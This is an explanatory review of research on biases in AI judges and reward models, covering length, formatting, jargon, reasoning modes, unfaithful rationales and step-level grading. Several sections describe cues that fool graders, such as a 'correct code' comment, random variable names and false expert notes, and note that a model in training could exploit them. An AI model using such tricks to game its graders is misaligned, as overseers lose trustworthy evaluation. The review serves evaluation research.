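Early work on AI judges raised the concern that they favor longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 often judged the repetitive answer better. GPT-4 did so much less often.

Soumik's newer judges also differed from one another. In 50 pairs, one answer was meant to be a padded version of the other. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. On the same scale as before, the preference for the longer answer was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

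The test shows that some judges favor longer answers, but not that any favor shorter ones. Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but Claude's score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily happen by chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "padded" version was also shorter than the original.

As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that scored answers only by length would also pass this test, so the result is little evidence about Llama and the Gemini models. It is more informative for Claude and GPT-4o, because it shows that they reward extra words when those words add something.

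A judge could react strongly to an answer's length without preferring longer answers overall. This could explain why GPT-4o is neutral by Soumik's score even though changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of its verdicts in *Auditing the Judge*. The reversal rate counts changes in either direction, while Soumik's score subtracts one direction from the other.

In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs. The AI judges differed most from human preferences on length and on vagueness, defined as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. One specific answer explained that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version said that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. A judge that prefers the vague version rewards the number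 of points over the explanation.

### Asking the judge differently

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt. Three others had the judge score five criteria, reason step by step, or see the answers in both orders, with a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. A fifth combined those three. The other four used a majority vote over three runs, a panel of different models, a reference answer, and a fuller combination of methods. This table shows how often the judges agreed with human preferences on 400 comparisons.

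| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Five criteria | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The gains of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash under the combined method remain significant in both of Soumik's statistical analyses after correction for the number of comparisons. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning remains significant in only one of the analyses.

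Judges that agreed more with people were not always less influenced by layout. With the combined method, Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain in agreement may come from calling more ties. Flash called a tie in 4% of comparisons with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method, while people did so in 24%.

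Step-by-step reasoning did more to reduce the preference for Markdown, lowering it to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it increased some judges' preference for longer answers, with GPT-4o's rising from −0.04 to 0.26.

On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Asking with the two answers in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on this benchmark, because one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong.

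### "Correct code"

In the comparisons of layout and length, the judges mostly chose the better of two answers, and readers can disagree about which is better. With code, the question can be limited to whether a program works. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used that question to test six changes that leave a program's behavior the same. The test used 200 problems from beginners' contests for each of five programming languages. Each problem had one program that worked and one that gave wrong answers.

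A comment reading "correct code" at the top of the program increased acceptance the most. The table shows its effect on four judges from 2024 and early 2025 when they graded Python programs. All four judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Working programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 37% → 49% | 74% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% → 88% | 37% → 48% | 72% → 70% |
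| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 19% → 35% | 72% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 17% → 42% | 66% → 71% |

The comment mostly made the judges more lenient and did not consistently change how well they told working programs from faulty ones. Llama's balanced accuracy improved because it had been rejecting half of the working programs. A model in training could still exploit the effect by adding two words, which would raise the chance that Llama accepts a faulty program from 17% to 42%.

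Comments about a program's author had less influence than comments that misdescribed the task. Attributing a program to an expert had little consistent effect, but attributing it to a beginner made the judges less likely to accept it in 95% of the tests and changed accuracy by 5.6 points on average. When comments misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 87% to 60%.

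Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging. With this step, the comment "correct code" raised its acceptance of faulty Python programs by 7 points instead of 12, but its accuracy on programs without added comments fell from about 72% to 67%.

These results go further than the prediction about effort, because a plain statement that the work is correct affected scores more clearly than the reflective phrases and empty openings in the earlier experiments. Earlier work cited in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) supports the other half of the prediction, that admitting doubt lowers the score. In that work, judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty.

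False claims can even override evidence a judge has gathered itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge with access to the relevant system checked whether an AI agent had moved a database successfully. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the agent 0.99. When the same task came with a false note from an "expert", the judge again confirmed the 200 rows but scored the agent 0.70 and failed it. January 2026 research on judges of AI agents also found that fabricated content misled them more than styling did.

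### Jargon and unreadable names

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that jargon influences human readers by seeming to fill a gap in an explanation. The tests of jargon on AI judges and reward models can't show whether it affects them in the same way, because the tests did not separate circular explanations, which have such a gap, from complete ones.

The overall effect of jargon varies. The reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. In one pair, "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Human raters in the training data preferred jargon only slightly, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time. Jargon had much less effect on the judges in *Auditing the Judge*, changing 8.3% of their verdicts, barely more than narrative structure did.

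Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters. This makes a program harder for a person to read, but it made the judges more likely to accept the program in 80% of the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, accepted 31% of faulty Python programs, up from 19%. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of only two random letters raised acceptance, and longer names raised it further.

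Names made of random letters are about the least predictable text possible, so they should have lowered a program's score if judges simply favored predictable text. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Meaningless names may also hide a program's faults, and a judge may accept a program when it can't find any.

Adding one unused function to a program had no clear effect, but adding many did. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of faulty Python programs, up from 37%. The additions also made the programs more than five times their original length, so the increase could be due to length, apparent complexity, or both.

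### Structure that some experts find obvious

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, used the most recent judges in these experiments. It compared two ways of having a language model analyze a collection of documents. One used a single prompt, and the other took the model through a series of tasks, such as identifying hidden assumptions, looking for what was missing and challenging its own conclusions. The 758 documents came from machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy.

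Claude Opus 4.6 gave the structured analyses scores that were 16% to 32% higher, depending on the field. Judges based on GPT-5.2 also preferred them by 9% to 25%, and those based on GLM-5 by 8% to 27%. When judges from two model families were asked to pick the better analysis without scoring criteria, they chose the structured one 96.2% of the time.

Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which method had produced each one. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had credited the structured analyses most for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

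Only one of the four experts preferred the structured version, which makes it unlikely that experts share the judges' near-unanimous preference for it. If each expert had a 96.2% chance of preferring it, the chance that no more than one of the four would do so is about 1 in 4,700. But four experts are too few to show what most experts prefer, because one in four is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 81%. They are also too few to show whether the disagreement comes from differences between the three fields or from personal taste.

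The study calls the judges' preference an intrinsic bias because it persisted without scoring criteria. This shows that the criteria didn't cause the preference, but not that the judges were wrong. Someone new to hand surgery might be glad to have the field's assumptions spelled out, and the structured analyses differed from the others in content as well as form. The 96.2% figure may also exaggerate how strong the preference is. An analysis with a small advantage can win nearly every pairwise comparison if the judge notices the advantage every time, and *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park et al., 2025) argues that pairwise comparison amplifies AI judges' biases.

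Stories show a similar gap between AI judges and people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a group of AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for people. All five versions of the judge leaned the same way, but three used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B.

### Does knowing the subject help?

Stronger models are not reliably harder to sway. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. In Moon and colleagues' tests, comments that misdescribed the task shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1. These comments affected the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more than the 8-billion one, but "correct code" affected the larger model less.

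A model's size is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer to a given question. In Cai and colleagues' more direct test, knowing the answer only partly protected judges. The preference for Markdown on mathematics questions also doesn't show whether such knowledge helps, because both versions had the same content and there was no error for a knowledgeable judge to find.

The table sets the six predictions against this evidence and, for reflective phrases and coherence, the earlier experiments.

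| Prediction | Evidence from AI judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Visible steps and lists earn credit | Four of Soumik's five judges clearly preferred Markdown; list rewrites reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average | Supported for answers of similar quality; much weaker evidence that layout outweighs a clear error |
| Length earns credit | Three of the five judges favored longer answers; the other two had no clear preference | Supported for some judges |
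| Signs of effort earn credit, and doubt costs it | Reflective phrases and empty openings had uneven effects; "correct code" raised acceptance of working and faulty programs | Partly supported, with the strongest evidence for bare claims of correctness |
| Jargon earns credit, mainly where the reasoning has a gap | Reward models often departed from human preferences on jargon; it reversed only 8.3% of judges' verdicts | Supported for reward models, weak for judges; the part about gaps remains open |
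| Coherence earns credit, even with a false premise | Irrelevant facts sharply lowered most judges' pass rates; a wrong number used consistently won more acceptance than one that clashed with the working | Supported |
| Knowing the subject reduces these effects | Larger models were not consistently more resistant; knowing the answer gave partial protection | Partly supported |

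## Whether a judge that reasons first is harder to mislead

Suppose a solution multiplies 17 by 24, gets 418, and reasons correctly from there. A judge that does the multiplication itself gets 408 and rejects the solution. But a judge can also reason by restating the solution line by line. It then copies 418 into its own reasoning and finds that the later steps follow from it.

Reasoning first could make a judge harder or easier to mislead. It could help by giving the judge room for checks that a one-word verdict skips. But the judge has the candidate's answer in front of it as it reasons, so the candidate's argument may shape the judge's, and more reasoning may just repeat the same mistake. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In THEATER, reasoning models changed their verdicts more often than standard models did, and step-by-step prompts didn't reliably stop judges from accepting empty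 openings, but the same kind of prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4 reject superficially appealing answers.

### One model with reasoning on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* makes the cleanest comparison, because the Qwen3 models it tests can run with reasoning on or off. It asks versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to pick the better of two answers in RewardBench, a test with four categories, and presents every pair in both orders.

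Reasoning raised the largest judge's average accuracy from 79% to 90%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on problems that require reasoning and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat questions, but by only 1 point on ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time. On the reasoning problems, 16.6% of verdicts were right only with reasoning on, and 1.7% were right only with it off. Reasoning therefore seldom turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, though nobody had written these answers to mislead the judge.

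The improvement from reasoning also took only 1.8 times as much computation, while putting seven graded examples in the prompt took about 8 times as much and gained only 4.5 points. Running the judge three times and combining the verdicts gained less than 1 point, and providing a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 6. On safety questions, a written rubric beat reasoning by 95% to 88%, perhaps because grading them means applying a policy. The smallest judge stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning.

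The researchers then added irrelevant cues to 1,000 comparisons and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict as before. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, calculated from their figures.

| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Names a model or a human expert as the author | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 10.8% | 6.2% |
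| Demographic label on one assistant | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Answers in reverse order | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| Padding in the worse answer | 26.1% | 16.5% |

Reasoning helped with every cue, but much of the benefit seems to come from the judge changing its verdicts less whatever is added. The irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter gives a rough idea of how easily any addition changes a verdict. The claim about the majority changed verdicts only 2.6 points more often than that sentence with reasoning off, and 2.0 points more often with it on. Padding, which the researchers tested in two of the four categories, changed verdicts about 10 points more often than the irrelevant sentence in those categories with reasoning off, and about 9 points more often with it on. By this rough measure, reasoning hardly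 reduced the judge's specific bias toward longer answers.

### Reasoning models and their standard counterparts

Wang and colleagues tested much larger models in April 2025, before they built THEATER, and took a less favorable view of reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with its reasoning version, R1-70b. They also tested GPT-4o as a fifth judge.

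In the bandwagon test, the prompt falsely stated that most people favored the wrong answer. Over four sets of preference data, the reasoning model R1 lost an average of 20.5 points, compared with 32.5 for the standard model V3, and R1-70b lost 27.8, compared with 36.5 for Llama. Wang and colleagues still conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this, and R1 did fall from 73% to 37% on one set. But GPT-4o lost only 7.3 points without any reasoning training, so differences between model families mattered more than reasoning did.

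In the authority test, the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert or a cited source. This had little effect on accuracy with preference data but a large effect with exam questions, where the models chose from ten options instead of grading someone else's work. The table shows accuracy before and after the false claim was added.

| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
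| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 60% → 33% | 51% → 20% | 67% → 49% | 78% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 94% → 91% | 91% → 78% | 69% → 52% | 82% → 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (standard) | 41% → 29% | 40% → 20% | 69% → 52% | 76% → 70% |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 57% → 38% | 40% → 38% | 61% → 29% | 71% → 45% |

R1 resisted the false claim much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a model can often calculate the answer. In history and psychology, which depend more on recall, the two lost almost the same amount. R1-70b lost more than Llama in every subject except chemistry, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will be harder to mislead, even in subjects where it can often calculate the answer.

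Option order and irrelevant remarks also affected R1 less. On the chemistry questions, R1 scored 92% when the right option came first and 91% when it came last, compared with 57% and 37% for V3. On one set of preference data, attaching a remark such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" to the better answer lowered R1's score by 12 points, V3's by 30 and GPT-4o's by 24. But small differences in these tests mean little, because R1's chemistry score without any cue ranged from 76% in one test to 95% in another.

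The best evidence that judges incorporate outside claims comes from the reasoning R1 and R1-70b wrote during the bandwagon test. According to Wang and colleagues, the models first made their own assessment, then considered the claim about the majority and adjusted their criteria until they favored the majority's choice. In a chemistry example, a false citation led R1 to abandon a correct first judgement. A few examples can't show how often this happens, and the accuracy figures suggest that V3, which writes no such reasoning, was swayed more often.

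A later comparison gives clearer evidence that reasoning helps. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various biases than their non-reasoning counterparts, although length and position still biased AI judges in general.

### Partial credit for proofs

Picking the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether a proof with a gap deserves three points or five. *RefGrader* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged wrong proofs but was poor at awarding partial credit.

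*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study from ICLR 2026, examined how reasoning affects this kind of grading, using two data sets of competition mathematics with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Free-form reasoning often made the judges' grades less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with the human grades. When the researchers prescribed a structure for the reasoning, agreement recovered and often exceeded that of judges that gave a score without reasoning. The pattern was strongest in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1. A fixed structure may help by directing the judge to the same parts of a proof each time, whereas a judge reasoning freely may examine different ones.

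The most reliable method was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. This method ranked in the top three for all five models and came first for three. Procedures with several stages, such as a debate between judges, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

More structure doesn't always help either. RAND, a research institute, found that splitting a grade into separate criteria consistently did worse than using a single rubric. *Mixture of Graders* compared 13 grading strategies on the same two mathematics data sets and found none that was always best. For 76% of problems, the strategy that graded best was not the one that was best overall. Chance could produce a figure that high, since it would be about 92% if all 13 strategies were equally good. But a small model that used the problem and its reference answer to choose a strategy reduced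 the squared grading error by up to 27.8%, so the best strategy for a problem was partly predictable.

### What the written reasons leave out

If a judge's written reasons revealed what had swayed it, people could read them and discard the affected verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with false labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of everyday explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. A line in the prompt gave each text a source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or a date (1950 or 2025). The study then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

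GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini's figures were 58% and 42%. With the stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when those labels were swapped. In their written reasons, the judges never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

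GPT-4o's 30-point shift means the dates changed the outcome in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. In each of those pairs, at least one of the two verdicts depended on the dates, so at least 30 of the 200 written reasons left out something that decided the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the age, gender, ethnicity and education of the text's author. The table shows some of the more striking results. A positive shift favors the newer text or the educated author, and the negative shift is a slight preference for the author labeled white.

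| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Explanations | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Explanations | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Explanations | −3 points | 46% |

Qwen3 often mentioned ethnicity, although ethnicity barely affected its choices. When judging stories, it seldom mentioned education, which had a very large effect there. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was 18 points for explanations, where 10% of reasons mentioned the label, and 23 points for stories, where 2% did. Gender labels had almost no effect and never appeared in the reasons.

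Some of these shifts may be defensible, because an explanation from 2025 is more likely to reflect current science than one from 1950, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. But someone who read that GPT-4o preferred an answer for its clarity would not know that the date had affected the choice.

A more serious limitation is that both studies told the judge to give its choice first and a brief reason second, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. Reasoning that comes before a verdict might reveal more. The claim about the majority did appear in R1's reasoning, for example. But Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models followed hints planted in a question and rarely mentioned them in the reasoning that led to their answers. A judge's failure to mention a cue is therefore weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

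### Solving the problem before reading the answer

"Reasoning first" can mean that the judge solves the problem independently or that it follows the candidate's solution. The results conflict less once these two meanings are separated. None of the experiments that compared judges with reasoning on and off forced the judge to do one or the other, because the prompt contained both the question and the answers.

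*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct answer from a pair, they scored between 67% and 85%. Subramanian then had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer to each question and asked the decision models whether each candidate's final answer agreed with it. With this reference, 11 of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it reasoned before judging.

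Much of the benefit of reasoning on such questions may therefore come from having an independent answer to compare with the candidate's, because a candidate's argument can't influence a solver that hasn't seen it. The method depends on the solver getting the answer right, and GPT-5.6 was a much stronger solver than the smaller decision models.

Whether reasoning first helps also depends on whether the question has an answer the judge can check. That would explain why reasoning protected R1 in mathematics but not in history, and why it did little for the small Qwen3 judge on ordinary chat. A story has no answer to work out, so the judge has nothing comparable to check a misleading label or a confident tone against.

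Proofs fall in between, because a judge may know the right result and still have to find the gap in the argument. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 proofs that still looked mostly sound. Recent models with reasoning turned on graded them from 0 to 7. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with experts using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The best model reached only 0.53 when given just the problem and the proof. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

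Three of the four models examined more closely graded too generously, even though they had the solution and the scheme. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Kimi K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the competition platform MathArena has GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade each proof and takes the lowest mark when the three marks are within a point of each other, because such judges tend to be too generous. Neither source compares these judges with reasoning on and off, so reasoning may have reduced their generosity without removing it.

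### Judges released in 2026

Most direct comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025. No published experiment appears to have added the appearance of reasoning to answers and then tested a 2026 judge on them with its reasoning on and off. Several recent studies answer parts of the question.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same bias tests to two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The researchers counted the verdicts that changed when they added a cue and subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the prompt unchanged. Most earlier studies lacked this control.

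Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges punished it, sometimes rejecting the better answer because of it. The newer judges reacted to emotional wording and fake citations at least as strongly as the older ones. Averaged over all the tests, cues changed about 9 to 11 in 100 verdicts for the newer judges and about 9 for GPT-4o. Newer models have lost some old biases, but the average doesn't show how much the remaining ones differ. Some reactions may be justified, since the judges tended to mark down answers with fake citations and some of those citations were implausible.

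In this study, a claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B, which gave an explanation before each verdict. The same claim changed 26 and 27 in 100 verdicts from two decision models that were built on Qwen3.8-27B and gave no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the decision models also had different training and a different form of prompt, and that either difference could be the cause.

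Moral judgement, a related task, provides similar evidence. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that turning on reasoning made three of five leading models substantially less likely to change their judgement of a case when its demographic details changed, and made none of the five more likely to.

Subramanian also ran two 2026 models as judges with and without reasoning. The table shows their accuracy.

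| Test | GPT-5.6, off | GPT-5.6, on | Qwen3.5-4B, off | Qwen3.5-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (pick the correct answer) | 84.4% | 93.1% | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar (pick the answer that follows the instructions) | 87.8% | 89.6% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (pick the best of four) | 82.7% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |

Reasoning raised the small model's score by 17 points on LLMBar, where many of the worse answers are superficially appealing. This is good evidence that reasoning makes a weak judge harder to mislead. GPT-5.6 gained less than 2 points on LLMBar and almost 9 on JudgeBench, so reasoning seems to have helped it mainly to work out answers. Reasoning also slowed the small model, which took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop.

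RM-Bench would test the effect of style more directly, but Subramanian reports no RM-Bench score for GPT-5.6 with reasoning on. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 scored about 11 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was, even though it was instructed not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone by themselves.

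## Whether grading each step detects wrong reasoning

The judges that accepted solutions with a wrong number in the middle gave one verdict on the whole text. In step grading, a judge gives a verdict on every line. If wrong reasoning gets credit because judges overlook the faulty line, grading each line should help.

### The case for grading steps

Unlike an outcome grade, a step grade shows where a solution went wrong. It also prevents a right answer from getting full credit when the steps are wrong, as in the pupil's simplification of 16/64.

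At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on primary-school arithmetic. The error rates for final answers were similar, at 23.5% for models that learned only from final answers and 22.3% for models that learned from worked solutions. But human raters found at least one faulty step behind 12.4% of the right answers from the best system that learned only from final answers, against 3.8% for the best step-based system. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so both of these figures are rough.

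Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models only on whether the final answer was right. These models' scores matched human labels for the steps better than they matched the training labels. This may be specific to simple arithmetic, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar idea. It rewards a grader only for judging the outcome correctly, and reports that the grader also gets better at checking steps.

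OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) supported step-by-step grading with a larger study. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems, creating a data set called PRM800K. In their most controlled comparison, a large grading model labeled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The models trained on step labels were clearly better at picking a solution with the right answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because a reward model trained only on whether a solution failed has to infer which step was wrong.

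But the reward models were scored on whether the solutions they picked had correct final answers. A grader can do well on that test without finding mistakes in the reasoning.

### What a process reward model estimates

A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far, then scores the latest step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define the score as a probability:

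r_t = P(step t is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

For a solution with T steps, the scores give the probability that the first error is at step j, and the probability that there is no error:

P(first error at j) = r_1 × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j)

P(no error) = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T

If four steps score 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, multiplying the scores gives a probability of 0.34 that the solution contains no error. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.56. The labels normally stop at the first error because it is ambiguous whether the steps after it count as correct. For example, if a solution calculates 17 × 24 as 418 and then subtracts 18 to get 400, the subtraction is valid but the result is wrong.

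Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores. One bad step lowers the product sharply, but so does having many steps. Ten steps scored at 0.97 each give 0.74, and twenty give 0.54. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this particular penalty for length.

Other models that go by the same name estimate something different, the chance of eventual success:

v_t = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

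Researchers can estimate v_t without human labels by having a model finish the solution several times from step t and counting how many of these attempts, called rollouts, reach the known answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses rollouts in a binary search for the first error. If any rollout from the midpoint succeeds, the method searches the second half of the solution, and otherwise it searches the first. A 64-step solution then needs about six rounds of rollouts instead of 64.

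The chance of reaching the right answer from a step is an unreliable guide to whether the step is correct. If a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes, the method is wrong but the result, 1/4, is right, so every rollout from there will succeed. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that reasoning models make this worse because they often correct their own mistakes, so a wrong step can be labelled "correct". A correct step can also be labelled "incorrect" if the model doing the rollouts can't finish the problem.

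The step scores for the two quantities also need to be combined in different ways. If a solution's chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0, the last value already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying all three gives 0.4 even though success is now certain. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked best for models trained on labels from people or an AI judge.

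### Good selection without error detection

Step graders are often used for Best-of-N selection, where a model writes N solutions and the grader keeps the one it scores highest. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared this use with ProcessBench, a direct test of error detection. In ProcessBench, the grader must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on faulty and sound solutions, so a grader can't score well by accepting every solution.

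| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors but slightly worse than the others at selecting answers. The differences in selection were small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers did better than all three graders, at 66.2%. Still, a 16-point advantage in finding errors brought no visible gain in selection.

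Step grading is meant to catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, but Best-of-N tests count a grader as successful when it picks one. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems from ProcessBench. A grader trained on an older public set of rollout labels found the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. Their own graders, trained only on solutions where rollouts and an AI judge agreed on the error's location, found it in 56.0% with 7 billion parameters and 64.5% with 72 billion.

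Four of the publicly available graders gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these graders were partly grading the outcome rather than the reasoning.

o1-mini, a general reasoning model, did better than any of these specialized graders. When Zhang and colleagues prompted it to find the first error, it reached an average F1 of 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for their best grader and 61.9 for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The result suggests that a weak step grader may be unable to check mathematics, regardless of the labels it was trained on.

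### Checking an agent's actions

The strongest evidence for step grading comes from a task with a written procedure. The *trajectory-judge* experiment simulated a customer-support desk where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, either pay a refund or pass the case on, and then reply. The experiment copied correct runs and introduced a single fault into each copy.

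Four types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged:

- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- paying a refund without checking eligibility
- refunding the wrong amount

The test included 50 runs of each type. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw every step and was told to check each one flagged all 200 flawed runs and none of 100 clean ones.

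When the same model saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean originals of those runs just as often. It couldn't have detected the faults, because the text it saw was identical in both versions. Reporting only the share of faulty runs it flagged would therefore have made it seem able to detect them.

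The instruction to check each step also mattered. In a later test, the judge saw all the steps but was told to judge only the reply. It flagged 69% of the 200 faults and none of the clean originals. It caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs where the agent looked up the order twice.

A hundred clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of the judge's alarms would be false if only 5% of real runs were faulty. Model size or prompting can also undo the benefit. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the main test, including every clean one.

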